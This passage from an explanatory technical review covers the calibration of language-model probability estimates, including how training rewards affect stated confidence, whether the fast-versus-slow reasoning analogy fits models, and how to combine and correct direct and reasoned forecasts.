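How trustworthy a direct or reasoned estimate is depends largely on what the model's training rewarded. Pretraining, which teaches a network to predict the next token of ordinary text, tends to produce calibrated token probabilities. Later training that turns the network into an assistant or a reasoning model usually makes those probabilities less calibrated, unless developers also reward honest probabilities.

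### How later training affects calibration

The pretrained GPT-4 model's token probabilities were well calibrated, but post-training, meaning all training after pretraining, made their calibration worse. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 made this effect widely known.

Nakkiran and colleagues explain why pretraining helps calibration. If a network gives its top answer 70% on certain questions but is right on only 60% of them, moving some probability away from that answer would reduce its prediction error, and pretraining usually makes such easy improvements. Training on people's preferences between answers doesn't push a model toward calibration in this way. In one family of Mistral models, the pretrained version and a version trained to imitate example answers were better calibrated than a version that also had preference training.

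Post-training also worsens calibration in newer models. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared pretrained and post-trained versions of six models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families. They read direct token probabilities for all four options on MMLU exam questions. The average ECE was 0.06 for the pretrained versions and 0.19 for the post-trained ones, or 0.22 when the prompt used the usual chat format. ECE rose from 0.057 to 0.109 in the largest Llama, but from 0.062 to 0.421 in the smallest Gemma.

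Stated percentages got worse too, with average ECE rising from 0.39 to 0.61. These figures are so high because the researchers asked about each option in turn, and three of every four were wrong. A model that assigned 86% to every option would also score 0.61. Depending on the method, the models' average confidence was 0.16 to 0.27 higher when an answer appeared as their own than when the same answer came from the user.

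Each stage of post-training may add to the problem. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), researchers asked versions of OLMo-2 to produce random answers in given proportions. The share of misplaced probability was 0.236 after pretraining, 0.321 after imitation training, 0.411 after preference training and 0.442 after reinforcement learning on checkable answers. This measures how well a model follows requested proportions, which isn't the same as calibration. Outsiders can't run such comparisons on most flagship models, because developers don't release the pretrained versions.

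### Rewarding an honest number

Reinforcement learning for reasoning usually gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If an answer has probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward is $p$ whatever confidence $q$ the model states, so a model that always says "100%" is not penalized for overconfidence.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract the Brier score from this reward, a method they call reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). With $c=1$ for a correct answer and $c=0$ for a wrong one, the reward is

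$$R = c - (q-c)^2$$

and its expected value is

$$p - \left[p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2\right] = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

The last term is zero only when $q=p$, so a model gets the highest average reward by stating the true probability. If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, the model averages 0.36 by stating 0.60 and about 0.24 by stating 0.95. A model that states the true probability averages $p^2$, so it gets the most reward by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

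Training needs a reward for correctness as well as the Brier penalty. With the penalty alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating 0% confidence. Some proper scores favour deliberately wrong answers even when combined with a reward for correctness. The logarithmic score, for example, penalises confident mistakes without limit. With this combined reward, an answer that has a 60% chance of being correct and is stated with 60% confidence receives about −0.07 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer stated with 0% confidence receives 0.

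Damani and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the necessary paragraphs so the model would often have good reason to be unsure.

| Training after pretraining | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | ECE on six other question sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Reward for correctness | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
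| Correctness and Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 |

When the model was rewarded only for correctness, its ECE equaled its error rate of 37% and its AUROC was no better than chance, so it must have stated close to 100% almost every time. Adding the Brier term removed nearly all of the calibration error and lowered accuracy by about 1 point. But the ECE on the other question sets was still high, at 0.21, so a model that learned calibration on quiz questions may well need more training before its forecasts are calibrated.

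The model trained only for correctness still gave its answers token probabilities that helped distinguish correct answers from mistakes. These probabilities had an AUROC of 0.72, slightly above the 0.69 for RLCR's stated confidence, but they were badly overconfident.

RLCR models also write an analysis of their uncertainty before stating a number. Leaving out the analysis raised ECE on HotpotQA from 0.03 to 0.09, while adding it to the model trained only for correctness lowered ECE from 0.37 to 0.34. The reward therefore mattered much more than the written analysis. All four versions still reasoned their way to an answer, so the comparison doesn't test direct estimates.

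### A number before reasoning and a number after

Finlay and colleagues' method, CALIBER, trains one model to give two probabilities. Before reasoning, the model states the chance that it will solve the question, and after reasoning, it states the chance that its answer is right.

In one of their test problems, one person catches the flu, 196 people have been infected after two rounds, and the task is to find how many people each person infected per round. The answer is 13, because $(1+13)^2 = 196$. The smaller of their two models left out the people the first person infects in the second round. Its equation had no whole-number solution, so it guessed 14. The probability it stated fell from 0.80 before reasoning to 0.30 afterwards.

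Suppose this attempt had been one of the 32 that the model makes at each question in training, and that 24 of the 32 were correct. The target for the direct estimate would be 24/32, or 0.75, in every attempt. The target for the reasoned estimate would be 1 in the 24 correct attempts and 0 in the 8 incorrect ones, including this one. The reward for each estimate is 1 minus its squared distance from the target, so the reward would be 0.9975 for the direct estimate of 0.80 and 0.91 for the reasoned estimate of 0.30. If the model had kept its estimate at 0.80 after reasoning, the reward for the reasoned estimate would have been 0.36.

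CALIBER's main results are for the reasoned estimate. On mathematics problems like those used in training, the 7-billion-parameter model had an ECE of 0.028, compared with 0.092 for a version of RLCR and 0.211 for training on correctness alone. For the 30-billion-parameter model, the figures were 0.022, 0.029 and 0.162, so CALIBER was hardly better than RLCR. All of these figures may slightly understate the error, because Finlay and colleagues used the same problems to choose which stage of training to report. On trivia, which they didn't use for that choice, CALIBER's ECE was 0.082 for the smaller model and 0.111 for the larger one, both better than RLCR's.

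For the direct estimate, they give only the average confidence on questions the model got right and on those it got wrong. Weighting these by accuracy gives the overall averages:

| Questions | Model size | Accuracy | Mean direct estimate | Mean reasoned estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 7 billion | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Mathematics | 30 billion | 0.82 | 0.93 | 0.83 |
| TriviaQA | 7 billion | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
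| TriviaQA | 30 billion | 0.57 | 0.89 | 0.68 |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 7 billion | 0.38 | 0.52 | 0.43 |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 30 billion | 0.58 | 0.89 | 0.59 |
| SimpleQA | 7 billion | 0.05 | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| SimpleQA | 30 billion | 0.05 | 0.88 | 0.45 |

The larger model's direct estimates averaged about 0.9 whether it went on to solve 82% of the questions or 5%. Its reasoned estimates were much closer to its accuracy. The smaller model's direct estimates were more sensible, and on trivia their average was closer to its accuracy than the average of its reasoned estimates. By contrast, when Sarfati and colleagues forced the forecaster to answer immediately, it stated about the same confidence as after reasoning.

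The larger model may have had too little training on the direct estimate. The algorithm learns by comparing attempts at the same question, and the direct estimate has the same target in each one. If the model outputs 0.9 every time, every attempt gets the same reward and the algorithm has nothing to learn from. Finlay and colleagues saw direct estimates collapse to a few values in this way, so they began by training those estimates alone. This stage took 400 of the 500 training steps for the smaller model, but only 100 for the larger one.

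They also trained versions that stated confidence only before reasoning. On mathematics, the ECE was 0.070 for the smaller model and 0.023 for the larger one. But the larger model's AUROC was 0.508, so it had learned roughly how often it was right but almost nothing about which questions it would get right. CALIBER's reasoned estimates had AUROCs of about 0.8. Some of this gap is unavoidable, since confidence stated before reasoning can't depend on how well the reasoning goes.

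Swapping the two targets made the reasoned estimates worse calibrated on all three question sets outside mathematics. For the larger model on trivia, ECE rose from 0.111 to 0.256. The swap may not be the only cause, because the training schedules also differed. The swapped version had 400 steps of preliminary training and 100 of joint training, the reverse of the larger CALIBER model's schedule.

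### When the outcome is a matter of chance

A reward for matching the outcome does more harm when the same question can have different outcomes. Suppose 60% of people would choose option A in a survey, and a model chooses A with probability $u$. If the reward is 1 for matching a random person's choice, the expected reward is

$$0.6u + 0.4(1-u) = 0.4 + 0.2u$$

which is highest at $u=1$. Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *What a Calibrated Probability Hides*, measured this effect on survey questions with a small Qwen3.5 model. On their measure of distance from the real spread of opinion, where 0 is a perfect match, the model scored 0.060 before training, 0.182 after training on exact matches and 0.036 after training on a proper score. This supports Ni and colleagues' suspicion that rewarding a single correct answer makes reasoning models worse at predicting disagreement.

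Even a proper score can fail if the training algorithm distorts it. Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, found such a distortion in Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common algorithm for training reasoning models. GRPO samples a group of replies to the same question and reinforces each according to

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

where $r_i$ is the reply's reward and the mean and standard deviation are those of the group. The division causes the trouble.

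Take an event with a true chance of 70% and a group of two forecasts, 0.7 and 0.9, rewarded with the negative Brier score. If the event happens, the 0.9 forecast beats the group's average by 0.04. If it doesn't, the 0.9 forecast falls short by 0.16. On average it comes out behind, as it should:

$$0.7 \times 0.04 - 0.3 \times 0.16 = -0.02$$

Dividing by the standard deviation scales both differences to a magnitude of 1. The average is then $0.7 - 0.3 = +0.4$, so GRPO reinforces the overconfident forecast. The division removes the information that a confident miss lowers the reward four times as much as a confident hit raises it. In larger groups the division removes less of this information, but it still favors overconfidence, and the effect grows as the forecasts become more extreme.

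Bereket and Leskovec tested this on simulated events from 20 categories, each with its own true frequency. GRPO pushed forecasts to 1%, the lowest available value, for categories with a true frequency below one half, and to 99%, the highest, for those above. ECE was 0.239, and leaving out the division lowered it to 0.002. With or without the division, 75% of forecasts were on the right side of 50%, so a test of accuracy alone would have missed the problem.

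Bereket and Leskovec then used results from real experiments to train Qwen3-4B to predict whether reducing a gene's activity would strongly affect a given pattern of activity in cells. ECE was 0.292 with GRPO and 0.036 without the division. The first figure makes GRPO look somewhat worse than it should, because it comes from late in training, after performance on separate test questions had started to fall. Two other algorithms, PPO and RLOO, also gave well-calibrated forecasts. Bereket and Leskovec used a logarithmic reward in both experiments. They calculated a similar bias for the Brier score but didn't train a model with it.

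This matters for training on forecasting questions because every attempt at a question is scored against the same outcome, which may have been partly luck. Leaving out the division is an easy fix, which Finlay and colleagues used when they trained CALIBER.

### Models that start with only a few numbers

Even with a good reward and a sound algorithm, training can't teach a model to state confidence levels it never samples. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, sampled the confidence that Qwen3-8B, Gemma 4 and OLMo 3 stated before calibration training. Fewer than 5% of the replies gave a confidence below 0.5, and most wrong answers also came with high confidence.

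Reinforcement learning changes the model's preference for a given number in proportion to

$$\pi_i\,(u_i - \bar{u})$$

where $\pi_i$ is how often the model states the number, $u_i$ is the average reward for stating it, and $\bar{u}$ is the average reward over all the numbers the model states. Suppose the model has a 20% chance of being right but states 0.95 in 98% of its replies and 0.20 in the rest. Under a Brier reward, the push toward 0.20 is about 13 times weaker than it would be if the model stated each number half the time.

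When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR, ECE fell during training but AUROC didn't improve. The model seemed to lower its confidence in all its answers without learning which were more likely to be wrong. In the final results, however, AUROC on the mathematics tests was 0.82 after RLCR, compared with 0.72 for the original model. Confidence still responded weakly to difficulty. Accuracy was 39.1% lower on one set of mathematics problems than on an easier one, while mean confidence was only 9.7% lower.

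CalibSFT first trains the model to imitate replies that state a wider range of probabilities. The target probability for each reply is halfway between the model's success rate on the question and 1 if the reply is correct, or 0 if it is wrong. If 30 of 50 attempts are right, the correct ones get 0.8 and the wrong ones 0.3, so the average target still equals the success rate of 0.6. The training set has equal numbers of replies for each target value, because otherwise 61% of the targets would be 0 or 1. The model learns to state low confidence after wrong answers without learning to imitate the reasoning that led to them.

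Starting RLCR from this point lowered ECE from 0.145 to 0.086 on mathematics and from 0.312 to 0.182 on other subjects, and raised AUROC on both. CalibSFT without reinforcement learning also improved calibration, but AUROC on the other subjects fell from 0.66 to 0.61.

Training a model to imitate confidence labels can also change how it reasons. Jang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Confidence Triggers Self-Verification*, had small models attempt each grade-school math problem ten times and used the share of correct attempts as the confidence label. They then trained the models on that label alone, leaving the reasoning and answers free to change.

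In the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, ECE fell from 0.207 to 0.057 and AUROC rose from 0.51 to 0.81. The model checked its work, with phrases such as "let me double-check", in 20% of its replies, up from less than 1.5%. Its replies were longest when its confidence was low. Accuracy rose from 68.7% to 71.3%, and from 41.2% to 56.6% on harder problems that weren't part of the training.

The model stated its confidence after the reasoning, although the title suggests that stating low confidence leads the model to check its work. More likely, the training made both the reasoning and the stated confidence more sensitive to difficulty. The labels did matter, since with random labels accuracy was about 2 points lower and replies were shorter. But ECE still fell to about 0.11, roughly half its original value, so some of the improvement may have come just from teaching the model to use lower numbers.

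Jang and colleagues also tried asking the model for its confidence before it reasoned. Accuracy fell below the original model's, and it fell sharply unless they penalised changes to the way the model reasoned and answered. With CALIBER, the model also states its confidence before reasoning, but its accuracy on mathematics was only 1 to 2 points lower than with the reward for correctness alone, so training a direct estimate needn't reduce accuracy much.

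## Whether the two-process account of human judgment fits language models

A direct answer from a language model looks like Type 1 judgment, and a chain of thought looks like Type 2 deliberation. The analogy is popular enough that *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) borrows the term "System 1" from psychology for systems built to make fast decisions. The analogy works fairly well for puzzles with a tempting wrong answer, but it is a poor predictor of whether a direct or a reasoned probability will be better calibrated.

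A good argument for the analogy is that Type 2 processes are defined by their use of working memory, and a model that writes out its reasoning can read its own notes. Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski compare this to a person solving a mathematical problem on a notepad (*Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models*, 2022). Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues treat a model with reasoning switched off as a stand-in for Type 1 processing and the same model at high reasoning effort as a stand-in for Type 2 (*A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*, 2026). They claim only that the behaviour is similar, not that the model contains two systems.

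### Puzzles with a tempting answer

Hagendorff and colleagues wrote 150 new puzzles like the bat-and-ball problem. In one, a colony of bats doubles every day and fills a cave in 60 days, and the question is when the cave was half full. The answer is day 59, but many people say 30.

| Who answered | Right | Tempting answer | Other mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 38% | 55% | 7% |
| GPT-3 (davinci-003) | 5% | 80% | 15% |
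| GPT-3, told to use algebra | 28% | 29% | 43% |
| GPT-4 | 96% | 0% | 4% |
| GPT-4, told not to explain | 88% | 10% | 2% |

Reasoning kept GPT-3 from giving the tempting answer, but more often than not the model made a different mistake. GPT-4 normally wrote out its reasoning, but it still solved 88% of the puzzles when the researchers told it to give the shortest possible answer. Most of the improvement over GPT-3 therefore didn't depend on written reasoning.

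These models are now old, and later work still finds human-like mistakes. *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning* (2025) tested 38 models on logic problems. In stronger models, a larger share of the wrong answers tended to be ones that a theory of human reasoning predicts. The correlation was modest (0.36) and concerns the kind of mistake, not the number.

### Base-rate and conjunction problems

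Li and Rui (2024), in *Dual Traits in Probabilistic Reasoning of Large Language Models*, gave six models a description of Jason, one of 100 professors. In one version, 75 of the professors teach computer science and 25 teach humanities. In the other, the numbers are reversed. Each model had to give the probability that Jason is a computer scientist.

Suppose the description is $D$ times as likely for a computer scientist as for a humanities professor. By Bayes' rule, the odds that Jason is a computer scientist should be $3D$ in one version and $D/3$ in the other, so they should differ by a factor of 9 whatever the description.

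When the description suggested neither field, four of the six models had a ratio of about 9. When the description fitted the stereotype of a computer scientist, the ratios were between 1.2 and 2.6. GPT-4o, for example, gave 78% when computer scientists were the majority and 74% when they were the minority. If 78% was right, the second answer should have been 28%. People neglected base rates more evenly. In similar experiments, their ratio was about 2 with every kind of description, when it should have been 5.4.

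Li and Rui conclude that the models have two modes of judgment, one that follows Bayes' rule and one that relies on similarity, much like System 2 and System 1. But the models that followed Bayes' rule could have done so by copying the 75% or 25% from the prompt. Like the volunteers in Saskatchewan, they may have used only one piece of information, which doesn't require two kinds of process.

The effect of wording is better evidence for the analogy. Changing "indicate your probability" to "compute your probability" could be enough to make the models work through Bayes' rule step by step, which corrected the bias.

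This was much harder to achieve when the models had to supply the base rates themselves. In another test, GPT-4o estimated which of three subjects a graduate student was studying, from a description written to fit the least common one. Over several increasingly explicit prompts, it mentioned Bayes' rule but kept judging by resemblance. When it finally did the calculation, it used a base rate of 10% to 30% for the least common subject, though it estimated 2% to 4% when asked separately. If the description multiplies the odds of this subject by five, a base rate of 3% gives a probability of 13%, while a base rate of 20% gives 56%. A model that chooses its own inputs can therefore reach almost any answer through a formally correct calculation.

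Familiar problems can also make a model look better at probability than it is. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) tested Jev, a decision model that writes no reasoning, on a conjunction problem like the Linda problem. Jev chose the correct option in all 500 responses to the original problem and the wrong one in all 500 responses to an edited version. Its average probability for the correct option was about 90% in the original and under 3% in the edited version. Each set of 500 responses only repeats one problem in two answer orders, so this is a much smaller test than one with 500 different problems. Still, the most likely explanation is that Jev had learned the answer to the original problem rather than the rule behind it.

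Reasoning doesn't necessarily solve this problem. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) includes a version of the Linda problem that says Linda is active in the feminist movement, then asks whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or active in the movement. The paper gives the reply of o1, a reasoning model, as an example of "reasoning delirium", apparently because the original problem had interfered with the reply.

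### Coherent probabilities

Forecasts can break the rules of probability even when nobody knows what will happen. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, asked four models for direct estimates about pairs of events, such as rain and cold on a random day in England. They also asked about combinations, such as rain or cold. For any events $A$ and $B$,

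$$P(A) + P(B \text{ and not } A) - P(A \text{ or } B) = 0$$

People's estimates typically give a positive number here, and so did the models'. One explanation is that people draw a few samples from memory or imagination and combine them with a prior expectation near 50%. With $N$ samples and a prior of strength $\beta$, an underlying probability $\theta$ produces an average judgment of

$$\frac{N\theta + \beta}{N + 2\beta}$$

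If $N = 8$, $\beta = 1$ and the three underlying probabilities are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5, the judgments are 0.34, 0.26 and 0.50, so the sum above is 0.10 instead of zero. The pull toward the middle adds the same constant, 0.1, to each judgment. Because the sum adds two judgments and subtracts the third, one of these constants remains. Larger models deviated less from zero, but none was fully coherent.

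If this explanation is right, reasoning might reduce the incoherence, since it tends to move estimates away from 50%. Zhu and Griffiths collected no reasoned estimates, so their experiment doesn't test this.

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, tested forecasters with and without a chain of thought. One prompt asked for a number "with nothing else in your response", and the other asked for detailed reasoning first. They checked the forecasts against ten rules of probability. For example, the chances that an event will and won't happen must add to 1, and a reworded question must get the same answer.

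Their main measure of a violation is the profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecasts. If a model gives probability $p$ to an event and $q$ to its opposite, the violation is

$$V = -2\ln\left(\sqrt{p(1-q)} + \sqrt{(1-p)q}\right)$$

The first measure is zero when $p + q = 1$. Forecasts of 0.5 and 0.6 give about 0.01, which is the threshold for failing a check. A second measure divides the error by the random variation expected if the forecaster estimated each probability from a limited number of simulations.

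The published tables don't show how much reasoning changes the violations of any one model. The nearest comparison is between o1-mini, which reasons, and GPT-4o-mini, which apparently gave direct estimates. These are some of their results on questions made from news articles:

| Check | GPT-4o-mini: violation | GPT-4o-mini: failed | o1-mini: violation | o1-mini: failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event and its opposite | 0.036 | 43% | 0.08 | 52% |
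| Reworded question | 0.013 | 27% | 0.06 | 53% |
| Two events in sequence | 0.062 | 88% | 0.07 | 66% |
| Three events in sequence | 0.084 | 85% | 0.04 | 54% |
| Average of all ten checks | 0.030 | – | 0.06 | – |

The reasoning model was less coherent overall. This may be partly because it answered each question separately, with a different chain of thought each time, which would explain why it did so badly on reworded questions. The measure also penalises extreme forecasts more heavily. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 add up to 1.1, just as 0.5 and 0.6 do, but the measure counts the first pair as twice as large a violation.

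The checks on sequences compare the probability that several events all happen with the product of each event's probability given the events before it. o1-mini failed these checks less often than the other model. Reasoning may help by letting a model break a scenario into parts and multiply their probabilities, which people fail to do when a detailed story seems more probable to them than a simple one. But the two models differ in more than reasoning, so something else may explain the result.

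Coherent forecasts aren't necessarily accurate. A model that always outputs 50% passes the first two checks in the table. When the researchers adjusted GPT-4o-mini's forecasts so that the probabilities of opposite outcomes came closer to adding up to 1, violations of that rule fell from 0.036 to 0.012, but the Brier score worsened from 0.185 to 0.204.

### Asking for a second thought

*Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models* (Pawitan and Holmes, 2025) is the closest match to the two-response experiments on people. Pawitan and Holmes gave GPT-4o, GPT-4-turbo and Mistral Large 2 questions on judgments about causes, logical fallacies and statistical puzzles. They asked each model for an answer without an explanation, then told it to "please think again carefully".

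GPT-4-turbo and Mistral did worse on their second answers, while GPT-4o did not. On the two-option questions about causes and fallacies, 62% to 70% of first answers were right. When Mistral changed an answer, the new one was right 36% of the time on one set and 32% on the other, about the rate expected if it had chosen at random which answers to change.

People in the two-response experiments rarely changed their answers, and when they did, the new answer was usually right. Mistral kept only 13% of its answers to the questions about causes when it was simply asked to reconsider. It kept 98% when Pawitan and Holmes first asked for its confidence and then explained that they always ask models to double-check. The simple request may have suggested that the answer was wrong. If so, the experiment mostly measured how readily the models give in to criticism.

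It's also unclear how much the models deliberated. Pawitan and Holmes told them in every prompt to be brief, so some second answers may have been direct answers too. The models' stated confidence reveals little about this, because GPT-4o and GPT-4-turbo rated their confidence at 100 out of 100 for every answer about fallacies.

### Tasks on which deliberation hurts

If the analogy holds, reasoning should worsen models' performance on the tasks where it worsens people's. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Mind Your Step (by Step)* on six tasks from psychology, and expected models to share people's difficulties on three of them.

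In one of these three tasks, the model sees 15 strings of letters that follow hidden rules and judges whether a new string follows them too. People often do this by feel and get worse when they try to put the rules into words. Reasoning lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 87.5% to 64.4%. Of the seven other models tested with and without reasoning, all but Claude 3.5 Sonnet also did worse when they reasoned.

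 Reasoning also made models worse at recognising faces, which are hard to describe in words.

In the third task, the model learns to sort ten vehicles into two groups over repeated passes. One feature predicts the right group 80% of the time, but each vehicle also has a unique colour, so the model could instead look up the earlier feedback on that vehicle. GPT-4o needed an average of 2.9 passes to learn the groups when it answered directly and 12.5 when it reasoned. When it reasoned, it seemed to rely on the imperfect feature. A forecaster could make the same mistake by giving too much weight to a rule that is easy to state.

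On the other three tasks, Liu and colleagues expected that reasoning would not hurt models as it hurts people. For example, people choose worse apartments when they deliberate over dozens of facts they saw briefly, but a model can reread them all. Reasoning mostly improved the models' choices of apartment and made no significant difference on a task about tilting cups of water. On a task about contradictory statements, it raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 53% to 94% on one set of questions but lowered Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 73% to 68%. The published version of *Mind Your Step (by Step)* (2025) describes the effects on tasks outside the first group as mixed. The human results are therefore useful only if we know beforehand which human limitations a model shares.

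Extended thinking has mixed effects in newer models too. *BrainBench* (2026) reports that it helps with questions about what a speaker means, but can lead a model to abandon a correct first answer on some physics questions and trick questions. In *SyntaxBench* (2026), which tests operations on letters and strings, thinking made Qwen3.6-27B worse at recognising palindromes and made almost no difference to Gemma 4.

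Halimeh and colleagues found that reasoning can also change which irrelevant cues influence a model. They had six recent models shop in a simulated grocery store. With high reasoning effort, the models were less likely to accept a preselected product but more likely to follow information about other people's choices. This doesn't fit the popular idea that slow thinking simply removes bias.

### Correction, justification and contrary evidence

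The idea that deliberation corrects a first impression fits problems that a model can work out. GPT-3 gave the tempting answer far less often when it used algebra, and the models in the Jason experiment took account of base rates when they calculated. The idea fits forecasts much less well. In the forecasting model that Sarfati and colleagues tested, reasoning seldom corrected a wrong forced answer. Strong models also get many of the classic puzzles right immediately, so deliberation has little to correct, as in the two-response experiments on people.

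If reasoning mainly justifies a first answer, confidence should rise whether or not the answer is right. It did on the exam questions of Fu and colleagues, but much of that rise probably came from copying. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) provides better evidence. On questions about what other people believe, reasoning models often started from the answer options and tried to justify them. They did this less when they had to reason first and then match their conclusion to an option.

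But reasoning can't just be a defense of the model's first answer, because Mistral abandoned its first answer too easily for that. Liu and colleagues also had models explain how two contradictory statements could both be true, which makes people worse at noticing the contradiction. The models noticed it about as well as when they reasoned without this instruction. Reasoning also lowered the larger CALIBER model's confidence on hard factual questions, where justification should have raised it.

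The prediction that deliberation helps only when it brings in contrary evidence best fits the results on stated confidence in answers. Both R1-Distill and the people in Koriat's experiments were better calibrated after considering alternatives or contrary reasons. The instruction to "think again" may have helped so little because it tells a model to doubt its answer without giving it any reason to.

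Even this prediction doesn't always hold. Self-criticism didn't help every model that Mei and colleagues tested, and two-sided dialogue didn't make forecasts more accurate in Schoenegger and colleagues' study. The prediction has reasonable support for answer confidence but little so far for event probabilities.

### Where the analogy breaks down

The same network produces both a direct answer and a chain of thought, one token at a time. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) therefore describes intuition and deliberation as short and long chains of thought. On this account, a network may give considerable probability to several incompatible answers, and deliberation is a learned habit of settling on one that can be justified. Reasoning would then make probabilities more extreme simply because it reaches a conclusion, even if the conclusion is wrong. This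 account explains the exam results better than one in which a slow system checks a fast one.

A model that answers directly still completes its usual computation on the whole prompt, but it doesn't write out intermediate steps. It is therefore more like a person doing a sum in their head than a person answering under a deadline. Cutting off a reasoning model's chain of thought is closer to imposing a deadline.

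People decide whether to think further based partly on how confident they feel, but Halimeh and colleagues point out that a model's training and settings typically determine how much it reasons. A model may therefore reason at length about a question it could have answered immediately, or give a direct answer to one it could not get right without reasoning.

Finally, training can turn the results of reasoning into direct answers. Practice does this for people too, but in a model it can happen quickly and without any understanding of the rule. When Hagendorff and colleagues put two solved examples in the prompt, GPT-3's accuracy rose from 2% to 92% on a type of puzzle that it could solve by repeating a number from the question.

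Training can also make direct answers worse. *OptimalThinkingBench* (2025) found that Qwen3 with thinking switched off was less accurate on numerical questions than the older Qwen2.5, perhaps because adding a thinking mode had weakened the direct one. A comparison of direct and reasoned estimates can therefore give different results in the next version of the same model, even with the same questions and prompts.

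## Combining and correcting immediate and reasoned forecasts

Whether a direct or a reasoned estimate is better can change with the model and the question, so someone who needs a forecast should collect both and keep track of how each performs. A reasonable procedure is:

1. Write down the question, the deadline and the rule that will decide the outcome.
2. Give the model recent evidence.
3. Ask for a direct estimate.
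4. Ask for about five reasoned estimates, each in a fresh conversation.
5. Average them.
6. Correct the average with a rule fitted to earlier questions whose outcomes are known.
7. Record every number and score it when the outcome arrives.

Experiments provide good evidence that searching, averaging and recalibrating improve forecasts, but nobody seems to have measured how much it helps to add a direct estimate to several reasoned ones.

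### The question and the evidence

One question in *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* was whether Starship, SpaceX's largest rocket, would lift off before 1 May 2023. The resolution rule required the rocket to leave the launchpad intact and under its own power by 11:59 pm Eastern time on 30 April. Without such a rule, two estimates might differ only because they were based on different assumptions about whether an explosion on the pad counts as a liftoff.

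Models also need news, because their training data ends months before most forecasts. The 2024 system that answered the Starship question broke each question into smaller ones, searched for articles on all of them, discarded the irrelevant ones and summarised the rest. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) let the model choose its own searches and follow up on what it found. On 64 prediction markets that were still open when the system made its forecasts, it had a Brier score of 0.100 with search and 0.361 without. Always answering 50% would have scored 0.25, so without news the system must often have been confident and wrong. The benefit was much smaller on ForecastBench, where search improved the score from 0.123 to 0.114.

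*Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts* (2026) suggests why missing news can make forecasts so much worse. Models' forecasts differed from market prices mainly when the models confidently recalled related facts incorrectly, rather than when they lacked those facts. Putting the key facts in the prompt is therefore worthwhile even if the model seems to recall them already.

### Taking the estimates

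A direct estimate takes little compute and isn't always less accurate than a reasoned one. In the 2024 tests without news, GPT-4's Brier score was 0.208 with a direct prompt and 0.209 with a scratchpad. Reasoning worsened Llama 2 13B's score from 0.226 to 0.268 and improved Gemini Pro's from 0.243 to 0.230. The two estimates should come from separate conversations, since models tend to favour an answer they gave earlier in the same conversation.

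If the token probabilities are available, the direct estimate can use more than the single number the model would write. Soru and Marshall (2025), in *Leveraging Log Probabilities in Language Models to Forecast Future Events*, average all the numbers the model might have written, weighted by their token probabilities:

$$\hat{p} = \frac{\sum_i \pi_i\, p_i}{\sum_i \pi_i}$$

The estimate is the average of the numbers $p_i$ that the model might write, weighted by their token probabilities $\pi_i$. If the model would write "10%" with probability 0.5, "20%" with probability 0.3 and "30%" with probability 0.2, the estimate is 17%. Soru and Marshall's system scored 0.186 on 72 events, better than the 0.236 for GPT-4o alone. But the system also had recent news and a correction fitted to past outcomes, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement came from the averaging.

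If the model can search, it should do a new search for each reasoned estimate. Separate runs often find different evidence, and one may find something important that the others missed.

### Why averaging helps

Suppose a model gives four reasoned estimates for the Starship launch: 0.95, 0.90, 0.35 and 0.80. Perhaps the low one came from a chain of thought about the frozen valve that had stopped an earlier attempt. Starship did lift off, so the average estimate, 0.75, scores $(1-0.75)^2 = 0.0625$. The individual estimates score 0.0025, 0.01, 0.4225 and 0.04, and the average of those scores is 0.119.

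This improvement isn't luck. For any $K$ estimates $p_k$ with average $\bar{p}$, and any outcome $y$,

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_k (p_k-y)^2 = (\bar{p}-y)^2 + \frac{1}{K}\sum_k (p_k-\bar{p})^2$$

The equation follows from writing each error $p_k - y$ as $(p_k-\bar{p}) + (\bar{p}-y)$ and squaring it. The cross terms add up to zero because deviations from an average sum to zero. The left side is the expected score of one estimate picked at random. The right side is the score of the average plus the variance between the estimates, which here is 0.056. If the launch had slipped to May, the average would have scored 0.5625 and the single estimates would have averaged 0.619, again a difference of 0.056.

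Three of the four estimates beat the average. Averaging is guaranteed to do at least as well as picking one estimate at random, but not as well as picking the best one, which nobody can identify in advance.

The formula also shows how many runs are worthwhile. If independent runs have mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the expected score of an average of $K$ runs is

$$(\mu-y)^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{K}$$

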